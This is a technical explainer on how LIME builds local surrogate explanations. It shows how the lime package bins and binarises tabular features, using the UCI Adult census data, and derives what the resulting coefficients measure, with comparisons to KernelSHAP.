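# How LIME turns inputs into Boolean features, and how discretisation shapes its explanations

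## What LIME does and why it describes inputs as present or absent features

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. A model fitted to the records of past borrowers, for instance, might take in a new applicant's age, income and debts and return a probability of default. Many models combine thousands or millions of fitted numbers, and people can't tell from reading those numbers why one applicant scored 0.8 and another 0.3. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME as a way to find the reasons without reading the numbers. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025.

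Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, call an explanation ante-hoc when it comes from the predictive model itself, as when someone reads the weights of a linear regression, and post-hoc when it comes from a second model. LIME is post-hoc. It is also local, meaning that each explanation covers one prediction, and model-agnostic, meaning that it works on any model. It works on any model because it treats the model as a black box, only sending it inputs and reading the outputs.

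The 2016 paper opens with a medical example. A model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME returns a short list in which "sneeze" and "headache" count towards flu and "no fatigue" counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with what she knows about the disease. Each item is a fact about this patient with a weight attached, and LIME's explanations always have this form.

### The procedure and its objective

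A black box may be far too complicated to summarise everywhere and still behave simply around one input. LIME therefore makes many altered copies of the input, collects the black box's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. This simple model is the surrogate model. The formal statement is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the input whose prediction we want to explain and $f$ is the black-box model. For a classifier, $f(x)$ is the probability of one chosen class. $G$ is a family of simple models, and $g$ is a member of $G$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is large when $z$, an altered copy of $x$, is close to $x$ and small when it is far from $x$. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how poorly $g$ approximates $f$ under those weights, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for the complexity of $g$. The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the surrogate $g$ in $G$ that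 minimises the sum of $\mathcal{L}$ and $\Omega(g)$.

For the linear surrogates that Ribeiro and his co-authors used, the first term is a weighted squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Each altered copy appears twice in this sum, once as $z$, the form the black box accepts, and once as $z'$, the list of zeros and ones that the surrogate uses. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast a copy's weight falls as its distance $D$ from the original grows. In the version Knab and colleagues give, $D$ is the straight-line distance between the lists of zeros and ones, so $D^2$ is the number of components switched off. With $\sigma = 2$, a copy that lacks one component has weight 0.78, a copy that lacks four has 0.37, and a copy that lacks twelve has 0.05, so an error on a lightly altered copy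 adds much more to the sum than the same error on a heavily altered one.

For text and images, the penalty $\Omega$ is zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ components and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best $K$ components exactly is intractable, so the algorithm selects them with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then refits the weights of the selected components by ordinary least squares. The user sees each resulting coefficient as that component's influence. The limit of $K$ components is meant to help the reader. When Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations to lay judges, they allowed six words per explanation.

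### From an input to zeros and ones, and back

The list of zeros and ones is LIME's interpretable representation. The black box receives $x$ as $d$ raw attributes, which are numbers such as ages, pixel values or coordinates of words. The interpretable representation of $x$ is a vector $x' \in \{0,1\}^{d'}$, with one entry for each of $d'$ components that a person can recognise, and $d'$ need not equal $d$. Every component is present in the input being explained, so its vector is all ones. LIME makes altered copies by changing some of the ones to zeros.

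The black box cannot evaluate a vector of ones and zeros, so every $z'$ must be translated back into a real input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write this translation as $z = h_x(z')$, where the subscript shows that the mapping depends on the original input $x$. For example, $h_x$ can rebuild a photograph from $z'$ only because it has the original photograph to work from. This is why $h_x(x') = x$, even though $x'$ may hold much less information than $x$.

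*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses the example sentence "This is not bad." The sentence's vector is (1, 1, 1, 1), with one entry per word. The vector (1, 1, 0, 1) translates back to "This is bad.", which the black box scores like any other sentence.

For a photograph, the components are super-pixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction for general readers by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), uses a picture of a tree frog. A 1 leaves a patch as it was, and a 0 paints it grey. The network then returns a probability of "tree frog" for each partly grey picture.

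A row of a table takes an extra step, which is to divide an attribute's range into intervals, or bins. *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024) gives the example of a row whose second attribute is 70, where cuts at 40 and 80 divide that attribute's range into three bins. The entry for this attribute is 1 for any row whose value falls in the same bin as 70 and 0 for any other row.

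Converting the Boolean features back into an input is easy for the sentence and harder for the photograph and the table. Deleting a word leaves a shorter sentence, which most text models accept. An image model cannot take a picture with missing parts, and a table model usually needs a value for every attribute, so anything marked absent has to be replaced. For the photograph, the replacement is fixed once someone has chosen a colour. For the table, a 0 in the second entry means only "below 40, or 80 and above", so LIME has to draw a number at random.

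### The Boolean assumption

None of this requires the black box to take Boolean inputs, that is, inputs with only two possible values. It may take real numbers and respond smoothly to every one of them. What LIME assumes concerns its behaviour near the explained case, and one line states it:

$$f(h_x(z')) \;\approx\; w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d'} w_i z'_i \qquad \text{for } z' \text{ close to all ones}$$

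Around this input, the black box's output is roughly a constant plus a sum of separate effects, one for each component that is present. Each effect is measured against a single "absent" state. Lundberg and Lee call every method whose explanations take this form an additive feature attribution method, including LIME.

The left-hand side restricts what the surrogate can distinguish. Each component has only two states, and one of them has to represent every alternative to the other. In the table row above, values of 10 and 95 both become 0. If low values raise the black box's output and high values lower it, a single coefficient has to capture both effects, which may partly cancel.

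The right-hand side requires each component to have the same effect whichever others are present, which isn't true of negation. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why a neural network classified "This is not bad." as positive. LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although, as they point out, only the two words together produced that classification.

In an idealised version, the output is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, and the four combinations carry equal weight. The least-squares fit is then $-\tfrac14 + \tfrac12\,\text{not} + \tfrac12\,\text{bad}$. The fit includes the right words but gives each an effect of half a point, whereas deleting either word from the full sentence lowers the output by a whole point, and adding either to a sentence that lacks the other changes nothing.

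LIME's defaults impose both restrictions, but the two have different remedies. The sum comes from choosing linear models as the family $G$. The framework also allows decision trees, and a tree could test for "not" and then for "bad" and get the conjunction right. Changing $G$ cannot recover the difference between 10 and 95, because the vector no longer contains it.

LIME assumes that the model is approximately linear only near the input being explained, so the model can still be highly non-linear overall. Whether this assumption holds depends on the kernel width, which sets the size of the neighbourhood, and on how much the input changes when a feature is made absent. In a photograph of a frog, for example, painting out a patch of sky changes the image less than painting out the frog.

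### Why its authors wanted it

Explaining a model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs was already an old idea when LIME appeared in 2016. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) trace it to work from 1996. They say LIME added the interpretable representation, which let the approach handle images and text as well as tables.

LIME describes inputs as present or absent features because people may not be able to interpret the variables a model uses. A text classifier, for example, may turn each word into an embedding, a long row of numbers whose individual entries mean nothing to a person. Even a perfectly accurate linear model of those entries would explain nothing. Ribeiro and his co-authors concluded that the variables in an explanation may have to differ from the variables in the model. Their introduction for general readers explains that this is possible because LIME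 alters the input from outside the model, so it can change words or parts of a picture regardless of what the model computes from them internally.

Describing inputs as present or absent features also lets LIME explain very different models in the same terms. For the sentence "This is not bad.", LIME was applied to a logistic regression on single words and a neural network on sentence embeddings, and both explanations were weights on the same words. A team that replaces one model with another can keep the same style of explanation and compare the two models side by side.

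These units help people catch mistakes. One of the paper's classifiers distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed one of its predictions partly to the word "Posting", which comes from message headers and has no bearing on religion. The word appeared in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Because the explanation is in words, people don't need expertise to see that such a classifier will fail elsewhere.

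The argument is much weaker for tables, because an attribute such as age or income is already readable. Sokol and Flach say that a table may need no interpretable representation if people can understand its attributes from the outset. LIME was first proposed for text and images. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the table version from the public software, which bins numerical attributes by default. Bins let an explanation show whether being inside a range, rather than outside it, pushes the prediction up or down. They also match some everyday speech, since people say "high sugar content" more readily than "70 g per 100 g". These are reasons to use bins in some cases, but tables do not require bins in the way that images require some readable stand-in for pixels.

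### What present-or-absent features cannot express

The main limitation, which Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, is that some interpretable representations are too weak to explain some model behaviour. Their example is a model that predicts sepia-toned photographs to be "retro", which the presence or absence of super-pixels cannot explain. The tint covers the whole picture, so greying out one patch leaves it on all the others, and no entry in the vector represents it.

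"Why Should I Trust You?" reports a contrasting experiment with huskies and wolves. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then asked 27 graduate students what it was relying on. Before the students saw any explanations, 12 mentioned snow or background and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow or background and 3 trusted the classifier. The sample was small, and the flaw happened to be one that LIME's representation could express, because snow occupies a region of the picture that can be switched off as a super-pixel.

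Much the same goes for the paper's main test of faithfulness. The test used logistic regressions and decision trees that relied on at most ten words for any review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. But these models took words as inputs, so the interpretable representation and the raw attributes were nearly the same. The result is good evidence that the sampling and fitting work, but it has little bearing on cases where the two differ, as they do when an age is converted to a bin.

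The second caveat in "Why Should I Trust You?" is that a black box may be strongly non-linear even close to the explained input, in which case no linear surrogate will be faithful. The paper suggests measuring the surrogate's error on the altered copies and showing it to the user. This would often reveal that a weighted sum fits the black box poorly, but it may not reveal the sepia problem, because every altered copy is the same brown photograph with grey patches, and none has its natural colours restored. If the "retro" score fell steadily as grey replaced brown, a linear surrogate could fit very well, yet spread its weights over the patches and give no sign that the tint mattered.

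### The same vector with another meaning of "absent"

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, also fits a weighted linear model to vectors of present and absent features. Its weights come from a formula that makes the coefficients Shapley values, which are based on a game theory rule for dividing a total among contributors. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that feature joins the others, averaged over every order of joining. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) describes how the method keeps the explained row's exact values for the present features, copies values for the absent ones from rows of a background dataset, and averages the black box's outputs. KernelSHAP does not bin values, so a value of 70 stays 70 whenever it is present. The coefficients add up to the difference between this prediction and the average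 prediction over the background rows, so a different set of background rows can give a different explanation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the definition of absence is often the most consequential modelling choice in methods built on Shapley values.

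## How a row of a table becomes zeros and ones, and what is discarded

Ribeiro and his co-authors' method is available as a Python package called lime, which uses a default for every choice it makes in handling tables unless the user overrides it. These defaults matter a good deal because, as Sokol and Flach note, people tend to reuse the representation that came with the first explainers without asking whether it suits their problem. The API reference for LIME lists the defaults, and *lime tabular*, a copy of the source file that handles tables, shows the order in which the package applies them.

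The UCI Adult data, which Salesforce's *LIME for income prediction* uses to demonstrate the method, come from the 1994 US census and show whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The first of the 32,561 training records describes a 39-year-old man who has never married, works 40 hours a week and had a capital gain of $2,174. Suppose the black box uses only five of the 14 attributes: age, capital gain, weekly hours, marital status and sex.

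### Cutting at the quartiles

The explainer needs the training data before explaining anything. It divides each numerical attribute into bins, using as cut points the three quartiles, which split the sorted values into four roughly equal groups. For age in the Adult data, the cut points are 28, 37 and 48. A value equal to a cut point goes into the bin below it, so the man's bin is "over 37, up to 48". The explainer also stores each bin's share of the records, and the mean and standard deviation of the values inside it.

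| Age bin | Records | Share | Mean age | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 28 | 8,898 | 27.3% | 23.0 | 3.3 |
| over 28, up to 37 | 7,783 | 23.9% | 33.0 | 2.6 |
| over 37, up to 48 | 8,241 | 25.3% | 42.7 | 3.1 |
| over 48 | 7,639 | 23.5% | 57.9 | 7.6 |

The shares are not exactly a quarter because everyone of the same age goes in the same bin. Ties can also remove bins. More than 15,000 people in the file work exactly 40 hours a week, which puts the first two quartiles of weekly hours at 40 and the third at 45. The package drops the duplicate quartile, so weekly hours has three bins. Capital gain has only two, because 92% of people had no gain and all three quartiles are 0. The man's $2,174 therefore shares a bin with $99,999, the largest gain in the file. The setting's name, "quartile", suggests four bins per attribute, but the package gives no warning when it makes fewer.

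Categorical attributes such as marital status need no cut points, since each category already works like a bin. But the user has to code the categories as whole numbers and list which columns are categorical. According to the LIME API reference, the package treats every unlisted column as continuous. If someone codes fourteen occupations as 0 to 13 and forgets to list the column, the explanation may contain a line such as "3 < occupation ≤ 7", which groups occupations only because their arbitrary codes are consecutive.

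Binning discards a value's position within its bin. A man of 39 and a man of 48 fall in the same bin, so the explanation does not distinguish their ages. The bins are still in order at this stage, and a person in the youngest bin can be told from a person in the oldest.

In exchange, the explanation can refer to an age group, and the groups don't depend on the units of measurement. If income is recorded in cents or as a logarithm, the cut points move with the values and each person stays in essentially the same bin. The package can also cut at deciles or use labels to place the cuts, but it does neither by default.

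### Drawing the neighbours

LIME next produces 5,000 samples. The first is the man's own record, unaltered. For each of the other 4,999, LIME draws a bin or category at random for each attribute, independently of the other attributes.

Published accounts differ from the code on how LIME makes this draw. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* describes every bin as equally likely. In *lime tabular*, the probability of a bin is its share of the training records. The difference is small for age, because the four shares are all close to a quarter, but large for capital gain, which has two bins. Equal probabilities would give half of the samples a positive gain, while the code gives one to about 8% of them. The code also draws categories according to their shares of the training records, so about 33% of the samples have never married, like the man, and about 46% are living with a spouse.

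LIME then draws a number from each chosen bin using a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve with the bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges. For the age bin from 28 to 37, the curve is centred on 33.0 with a standard deviation of 2.6.

The table shows one set of draws that this procedure could produce.

| Attribute | The man's value | His bin or category | Bin or category drawn | Value sent to the black box | Match |
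|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 39 | over 37, up to 48 | over 28, up to 37 | 31.6 | 0 |
| Capital gain | $2,174 | over 0 | 0 | $0 | 0 |
| Weekly hours | 40 | up to 40 | up to 40 | 33.4 | 1 |
| Marital status | never married | never married | married | married | 0 |
| Sex | male | male | male | male | 1 |

The black box receives a row describing a married man aged 31.6 who works 33.4 hours a week and has no capital gain, and it returns the probability that he has a high income. Nobody in the data is 31.6 years old, since the census recorded age in whole years. A smooth model can handle a fractional age, but the example shows that the samples are artificial people rather than records from the file.

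The samples are artificial in more serious ways too. The Gaussian keeps a bin's mean and standard deviation but not the shape of the data inside it, and when the data are very lopsided, truncation changes the mean as well. Among people with a capital gain, the average gain is about $12,900 and the standard deviation about $22,400. More than a quarter of the draws from a Gaussian with those parameters would fall below zero, and removing them raises the average of the rest to about $23,500. Only about one remaining draw in twenty is as low as the man's $2,174. The samples that LIME counts as sharing his capital gain therefore mostly have a gain many times larger. If the black box treats large gains as a sign of high income, we will learn little from those samples about how a gain of $2,174 affected his prediction.

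Drawing each attribute separately also discards the relationships between attributes. The full Adult data record education twice, once as a label and once as a number, and the two always agree. LIME's samples will include people labelled "Doctorate" whose education number means ninth grade. Sex and family role are also separate columns, so about 13% of the samples will be female husbands, a combination that appears in only one of the 32,561 training records. The black box was trained on almost no such people, so its predictions for them are largely guesses, but LIME treats these predictions like any others.

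The code behaves oddly when at least a quarter of the records share an attribute's lowest value. The lowest bin then contains only that value, so there is no interval to draw from, and the package returns 0 whatever the value was. This is correct for capital gain, whose lowest value is 0. But if a third of people gave a 1 on a rating scale from 1 to 5, the black box would receive a rating of 0, which does not exist.

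*lime tabular* draws numerical attributes from one Gaussian over the whole column only when the user has switched binning off. The option "sample_around_instance", which centres this Gaussian on the explained row, also has an effect only when binning is off. LIME's API reference can mislead people here, because it describes numerical attributes as drawn from this Gaussian. If they turn the option on to get samples closer to the explained row but keep the default bins, they get the same samples as before.

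### Writing 1 for a match

LIME then marks each attribute of a sample as 1 if it matches the explained row and 0 if it doesn't, so the sample in the table becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). LIME fits the surrogate using only these vectors and the black box's outputs.

Sokol and Flach treat this step, binarisation, separately from binning because it discards different information. Binning makes an attribute less precise but keeps its order, which binarisation then removes by using 0 for every bin except one. This loses information only when an attribute has more than two bins or categories. Capital gain has exactly two here, so a 0 can only mean the other bin.

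The two steps make errors in opposite directions. Weekly hours of 33.4 and 40 count as a match even though they differ by 6.6 hours, while ages of 37 and 39 count as a mismatch with only two years between them.

### Weighting by the number of mismatches

A sample's weight depends only on the number of zeros in its vector, $m$. In the code, the weight is

$$\pi = \sqrt{\exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{w^2}\right)} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{2w^2}\right), \qquad w = 0.75\sqrt{d}$$

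where $d$ is the number of attributes and $w$ is the kernel width. With five attributes, $w$ is 1.68. The sample in the table has three mismatches, so its weight is $\exp(-3/5.625)$, or 0.59.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the default width as $\sqrt{0.75\,d}$, with the 0.75 inside the root, which would raise this sample's weight to 0.67. The formula in the original LIME paper has no outer square root, and using the package's width in it would lower the weight to 0.34. The package's documentation and code both give the width as $0.75\sqrt{d}$, so reproducing a default explanation requires that width and the outer root.

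Substituting the default width into the formula gives $\pi = \exp(-m/1.125d)$. A sample that matches the explained row on no attribute has $m = d$, so its weight is $\exp(-1/1.125)$, or 0.41, however many attributes there are. A person who shares none of the man's characteristics gets 41% of the weight given to the man himself. The default kernel down-weights distant samples only mildly, and its "neighbourhood" includes the whole dataset.

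In tables with many attributes, hardly any samples are close to the explained row. With ten attributes and four equally full bins each, an average sample matches the row on two or three attributes, and only about 2% of samples match on six or more. The chance of matching on all ten is about one in a million, so in a typical run the explained row is the only sample in its own box. LIME therefore fits the surrogate almost entirely to points outside that box.

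The weights discard the numerical distance between values. A 48-year-old who is otherwise like the 39-year-old man gets full weight. A 37-year-old and a 90-year-old who are otherwise like him each get 0.84, because each has one mismatch. If the black box's predictions change at age 60, the 90-year-old is a poor guide to its predictions for the 39-year-old, but the weights don't reflect that.

Counting mismatches avoids having to decide how differences in years, dollars and marital status compare. An ordinary distance between two people requires that decision, and there is no obviously correct way to make it. With mismatches, every attribute contributes either 0 or 1, so a user who knows nothing about the data's units can still get a sensible ordering of the samples. The drawback is that a mismatch on a trivial attribute reduces a sample's weight as much as a mismatch on the one attribute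 the black box relies on.

### Fitting the surrogate

The last step is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It predicts the black box's outputs from the vectors of zeros and ones, using the sample weights. With 5,000 samples, the penalty would shrink the coefficients in the five-attribute example by less than half a percent, so for practical purposes the result is weighted least squares.

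By default, the explanation lists up to ten attributes. If the table has more, the package first fits a regression to all of them and keeps the ten with the largest coefficients. If the user asks for six or fewer, it instead adds attributes one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. The 2016 paper instead uses a lasso procedure, which the package offers as an option. The explanation omits the attributes that aren't selected, including any small effects they had.

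The output lists each of the man's bins, such as "37.00 < Age <= 48.00", with its coefficient. Each coefficient has an exact formula in terms of the black box's average output over groups of boxes. The package also reports a weighted $R^2$, the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate accounts for.

### How much the two steps merge

Choosing one bin for each attribute defines a box. With ten attributes and four bins each, there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, boxes. Binarisation reduces these to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, vectors, so each vector stands for 1,024 boxes on average. In the five-attribute example, the four age bins, two gain bins, three bins of hours, seven marital statuses and two sexes make 336 combinations, which become 32 vectors.

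The merging is very uneven. A vector with $k$ zeros covers $3^k$ boxes, because each zero can stand for any of three bins. The number ranges from one for the all-ones vector, which covers only the explained box, to 59,049 for the vector of ten zeros. The representation is therefore finest at the explained case and grows coarser as samples differ from it in more attributes, which is roughly what one would want from a local explanation. This would be a better defence of the method if the weights fell faster, but most samples lie in the coarse part and still carry about half the weight of the explained row.

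Information theory gives the loss for a single attribute. Identifying one of four equally full bins takes two yes-or-no questions, so the bin index carries 2 bits. The match indicator is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and it carries

$$-\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14 - \tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

Ten such attributes go from 20 bits to about 8. These figures don't count what the binning had already discarded, or measure whether the lost bits mattered to the black box. The 0.81 bits kept for age are enough if the model uses age only to check whether someone is between 37 and 48, but not if it treats younger and older people in opposite ways, because the lost 1.19 bits include which side of that range a person is on.

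Sokol and Flach illustrate the harmful case with a small dataset of 24 points in two classes, red and green. They cut the plane into four columns and two rows, taking the classes into account when placing the cuts, and then consider explaining a point in the second column of the top row. The other three boxes in that row match the point on one attribute and differ on the other, so they receive the same vector. But the box to the left of the point is red and the two to the right are green, so binarisation merges classes that the bins had separated. The same happens in the bottom row.

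Better cut points would not have helped in this example, because the cuts were already in good places. The information was lost afterwards, when LIME reduced each attribute to a match or a mismatch. The same happens with any method for choosing cut points, unless it gives the attribute only two bins.

Accepting this loss keeps the explanation short. With ten attributes, LIME's surrogate has ten coefficients and a constant. Keeping the bins separate would take thirty coefficients, three per attribute with the fourth bin as a baseline. The twenty extra coefficients would describe age groups and income ranges to which the explained person might not belong. Listing the black box's average output for every combination of bins would take over a million numbers. Sokol and Flach describe binning as a deliberate exchange of precision for intelligibility, but they say binarisation loses information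 implicitly. A reader who sees "37.00 < Age <= 48.00" has no reason to suspect that the comparison group contains both teenagers and pensioners.

### Going back from the vector to a row

Many rows share the same vector, so LIME has to make random draws to turn (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) back into a row. One attempt might produce the married man aged 31.6, and another a widower aged 80 with no capital gain who works 12 hours a week.

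In practice LIME avoids part of the difficulty because it never has to invert a vector on its own. It draws the bins, derives both the row and the vector from them, and keeps the two together. Sokol and Flach mention this kind of record-keeping as a way to preserve the correspondence between vectors and existing rows. Record-keeping cannot make the correspondence one-to-one, and the regression is still fitted to samples that have identical vectors but different outputs.

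This puts a floor under the surrogate's error. The surrogate $g$ must give the same answer for every sample with the same vector $z'$, and the best single answer is the average of the black box's outputs for that vector. Whatever variation remains around the average is out of reach. Since the weight $\pi$ also depends only on the vector,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\pi\,\mathrm{Var}(f(z)\mid z')\big]$$

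for the randomly drawn samples. The inequality holds for any surrogate that takes the zeros and ones as input, including a decision tree or a neural network.

Suppose a black box looks only at age and returns 0.1 for people up to 28, 0.3 for those up to 37, 0.5 for those up to 48 and 0.7 for everyone older. Its output is constant within each bin, so binning alone loses nothing it uses. If the person being explained is in the 0.5 bin, a sample marked 0 on age could be in any of the other three, where the true outputs are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The best prediction for such a sample is the average over those bins, which is 0.35 with the Adult shares, and the typical error is about 0.25. The fit is poor because the vectors no longer show which of the three bins the sample is in, but a user might take it as a sign that this simple black box is too complicated for a linear model.

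Because LIME draws its samples at random, two runs on the same row with different seeds produce slightly different coefficients. Drawing more samples reduces this variation but doesn't lower the minimum error, which comes from the information the Boolean vectors leave out.

### One explanation for everyone in a box

LIME uses the explained row only through its bins. The cut points come from the training data, and the sampled bins and values are drawn at random, independently of that row. The matches, mismatches and weights depend only on which bins the row occupies. So two people who share a bin on every feature receive the same explanation, apart from variation due to the random seed. If the man in our example were 47 instead of 39, or had a capital gain of $50,000 instead of $2,174, LIME would give the same coefficients.

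The one small exception is that the explained row is itself the first of the 5,000 samples, so its own output enters the regression. With the same seed, explanations for two people in the same box would differ only through that sample. In the five-attribute example, even if the black box gave one person a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1, no coefficient should change by more than about 0.003.

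*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* points out that a surrogate that is constant within a box cannot match a model that varies there. Suppose the model's probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at age 45, inside the bin from 37 to 48. Any single value for that bin is wrong by at least 0.2 for someone in it. The jump may be the most important fact about how the model treats people in their forties, but the coefficient for age is the same for a man of 44 and a man of 46.

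Whether this is a defect depends partly on what the user wants. People generally expect similar cases to get similar explanations, and LIME gives every case in the same box the same explanation. If a clerk records someone's age as 41 instead of 42, or gets a salary wrong by a few dollars, the explanation stays the same unless the error moves the case into another box. An explainer that followed every small fluctuation in the model's output would be less stable and often harder to use.

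This stability ends at the cut points. When a 48-year-old man turns 49, he moves from the bin "over 37, up to 48" to "over 48", and LIME compares him with a different set of people. His coefficient for age may change size or sign even if the black box's prediction for him stays the same. The new bin extends to age 90, so his explanation at 49 has more in common with a 90-year-old's than with his own at 48.

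A person is more likely to be near such an edge when there are more attributes. Suppose one person in twenty is close enough to a cut point on any given attribute for a small error to move them across it. With ten independent attributes, about 40% of people are that close on at least one, so small changes in the input can still change their explanations.

With many attributes, two real people also rarely share a box. Ten attributes with four bins each make over a million boxes, and the 32,561 Adult records could occupy at most about 3% of them. Different customers therefore get identical explanations mostly in tables with few attributes. In a wide table, the same property shows up when someone varies a single case, for instance by raising an applicant's income in steps to see when the reasons change. The black box's output may change at every step, but the coefficients stay the same until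 the income crosses a cut point, then change abruptly.

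## What a LIME coefficient measures once features are binned

The explanation for the 39-year-old man from the Adult data includes a line such as "37.00 < Age <= 48.00" with a coefficient beside it. If the coefficient is 0.05, the black box's average output over the samples in his age bin is 0.05 higher than its average output over the samples outside it. This doesn't imply that each year of age adds 0.05 to his probability of a high income, or that he would lose 0.05 by being a little younger.

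### The large-sample formula

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* contains the theorem behind this interpretation. The theorem assumes that every attribute is numerical and has the same number of bins, $p$, that LIME draws each bin with equal probability, and that the black box's outputs are bounded, as probabilities are. It also leaves out the ridge penalty, which is negligible at the default settings.

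As the number of samples grows, the coefficient of attribute $j$ settles at

$$\beta_j = c^{-d}\left\{\frac{p^2c^2}{pc-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z'_j f(z)] - \frac{pc}{pc-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f(z)]\right\}, \qquad c = \frac1p + \Big(1-\frac1p\Big)r, \quad r = e^{-1/(2w^2)}$$

Here $z$ is a random sample and $z'_j$ is its value, 0 or 1, for attribute $j$. The weight $\pi$, the number of attributes $d$ and the kernel width $w$ are defined as before. Each mismatch multiplies a sample's weight by $r$, and $c$ is the average factor that one attribute contributes.

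The formula is simpler than it looks. The average weight of a sample is $c^d$, and the samples that match on attribute $j$ hold a share $1/(pc)$ of the total weight. Substituting these two facts gives

$$\beta_j = (\text{weighted mean of } f \text{ where } z'_j = 1) \;-\; (\text{weighted mean of } f \text{ where } z'_j = 0)$$

The proof starts from the standard solution of a weighted least-squares problem, $\hat\beta = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W y$. The matrix $Z$ holds the vectors of zeros and ones, with an extra column of ones for the constant. $W$ holds the weights, and $y$ holds the black box's outputs. If we divide $Z^\top W Z$ and $Z^\top W y$ by the number of samples, every entry becomes an average over samples and converges to a fixed value by the law of large numbers.

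The entries of the limit of $Z^\top W Z$ are the weighted frequencies with which samples match the explained row on one attribute or on two at once, and they do not depend on the black box. LIME draws the attributes independently, and a sample's weight is a product of one factor per attribute, so the weighted frequency of matching on both age and weekly hours is the product of the two separate frequencies. The two match indicators are therefore uncorrelated. When the predictors in a regression are uncorrelated, each has the coefficient it would have alone, and the coefficient of a single zero-or-one predictor is the difference between two group means.

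This argument also applies to the package, which draws bins in proportion to their share of the training records. Unequal shares change the two means, but the coefficient is still the difference between them.

The theorem gives a number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy, but the number is too large to be useful in practice. With five attributes, four bins each, the package's default width and outputs between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with 95% probability would take about $3 \times 10^{18}$ samples, while LIME draws 5,000. The evidence for trusting the formula at 5,000 samples comes from experiments. In repeated runs on linear models with 10 and 20 attributes, the average coefficients matched the formula's predictions. They also matched for decision trees and for Gaussian kernels, which are smooth bumps around a chosen point.

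### A contrast between bins

When the kernel is very wide, every weight approaches 1 and the formula becomes

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid \text{attribute } j \text{ in the explained bin}] - \mathbb{E}[f(z)]\Big)$$

The factor in front is there because the overall mean includes the explained bin. With four bins, the gap between the explained bin and the overall mean is three quarters of the gap between the explained bin and the other three, so the correction factor is 4/3.

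The default kernel is close to this extreme. With five attributes and four equally likely bins, the samples that match on age hold 28.5% of the total weight, compared with 25% without a kernel. With ten attributes, they hold 26.7%. The default age coefficient is therefore very nearly the difference between the black box's average output inside the bin and outside it, over artificial people whose other attributes vary over their full range.

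The coefficient for an age bin is the difference between the average output for people inside the bin and the average for people outside it. A coefficient of 0.05 means that these averages are five percentage points apart, however many years separate the two groups. A slope would instead give the change in output per additional year. The coefficient also doesn't show whether output rises or falls with age, because the people outside the bin include both younger and older people. It becomes a local slope per training standard deviation only when LIME's binning is off, as Patel notes.

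### The linear case

A linear black box shows most clearly how far a contrast can be from a slope, because its slope is the same everywhere. Suppose $f(z) = b + \sum_k \lambda_k z_k$, and we want the coefficient of attribute $j$. LIME draws attributes independently, so every other attribute has the same average inside and outside the explained bin, and its contribution cancels. What remains is $\lambda_j$ times the difference between the average value of attribute $j$ inside the bin and its average value outside. Every sample outside the bin loses the same factor $r$ for its mismatch, however far away it is, so the other $p-1$ bins count equally:

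$$\beta_j = \lambda_j \cdot \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b=1}^{p}\big(\mu_{j,b^*} - \mu_{j,b}\big)$$

Here $\mu_{j,b}$ is the average value that LIME draws in bin $b$, and $b^*$ is the explained bin. The kernel width has dropped out.

If an attribute's training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, its coefficient for a row with the value 1 depends on the number of bins. With four bins, the value falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose average is 2.5. The other three bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, with a mean of −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the model's weight $\lambda_j$. With five bins, the value falls in the middle bin, whose average is 0. The other four have averages of −8, −4, 4 and 8, with a mean of 0, so the coefficient is zero, whatever $\lambda_j$ is.

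KernelSHAP is a useful comparison because it uses each attribute's exact value. For a linear model with independent attributes, Lundberg and Lee give its result as $\lambda_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$, the weight times the distance from the average. When the value is 1 and the average is 0, this equals the weight. The table shows each method's result as a multiple of the model's weight.

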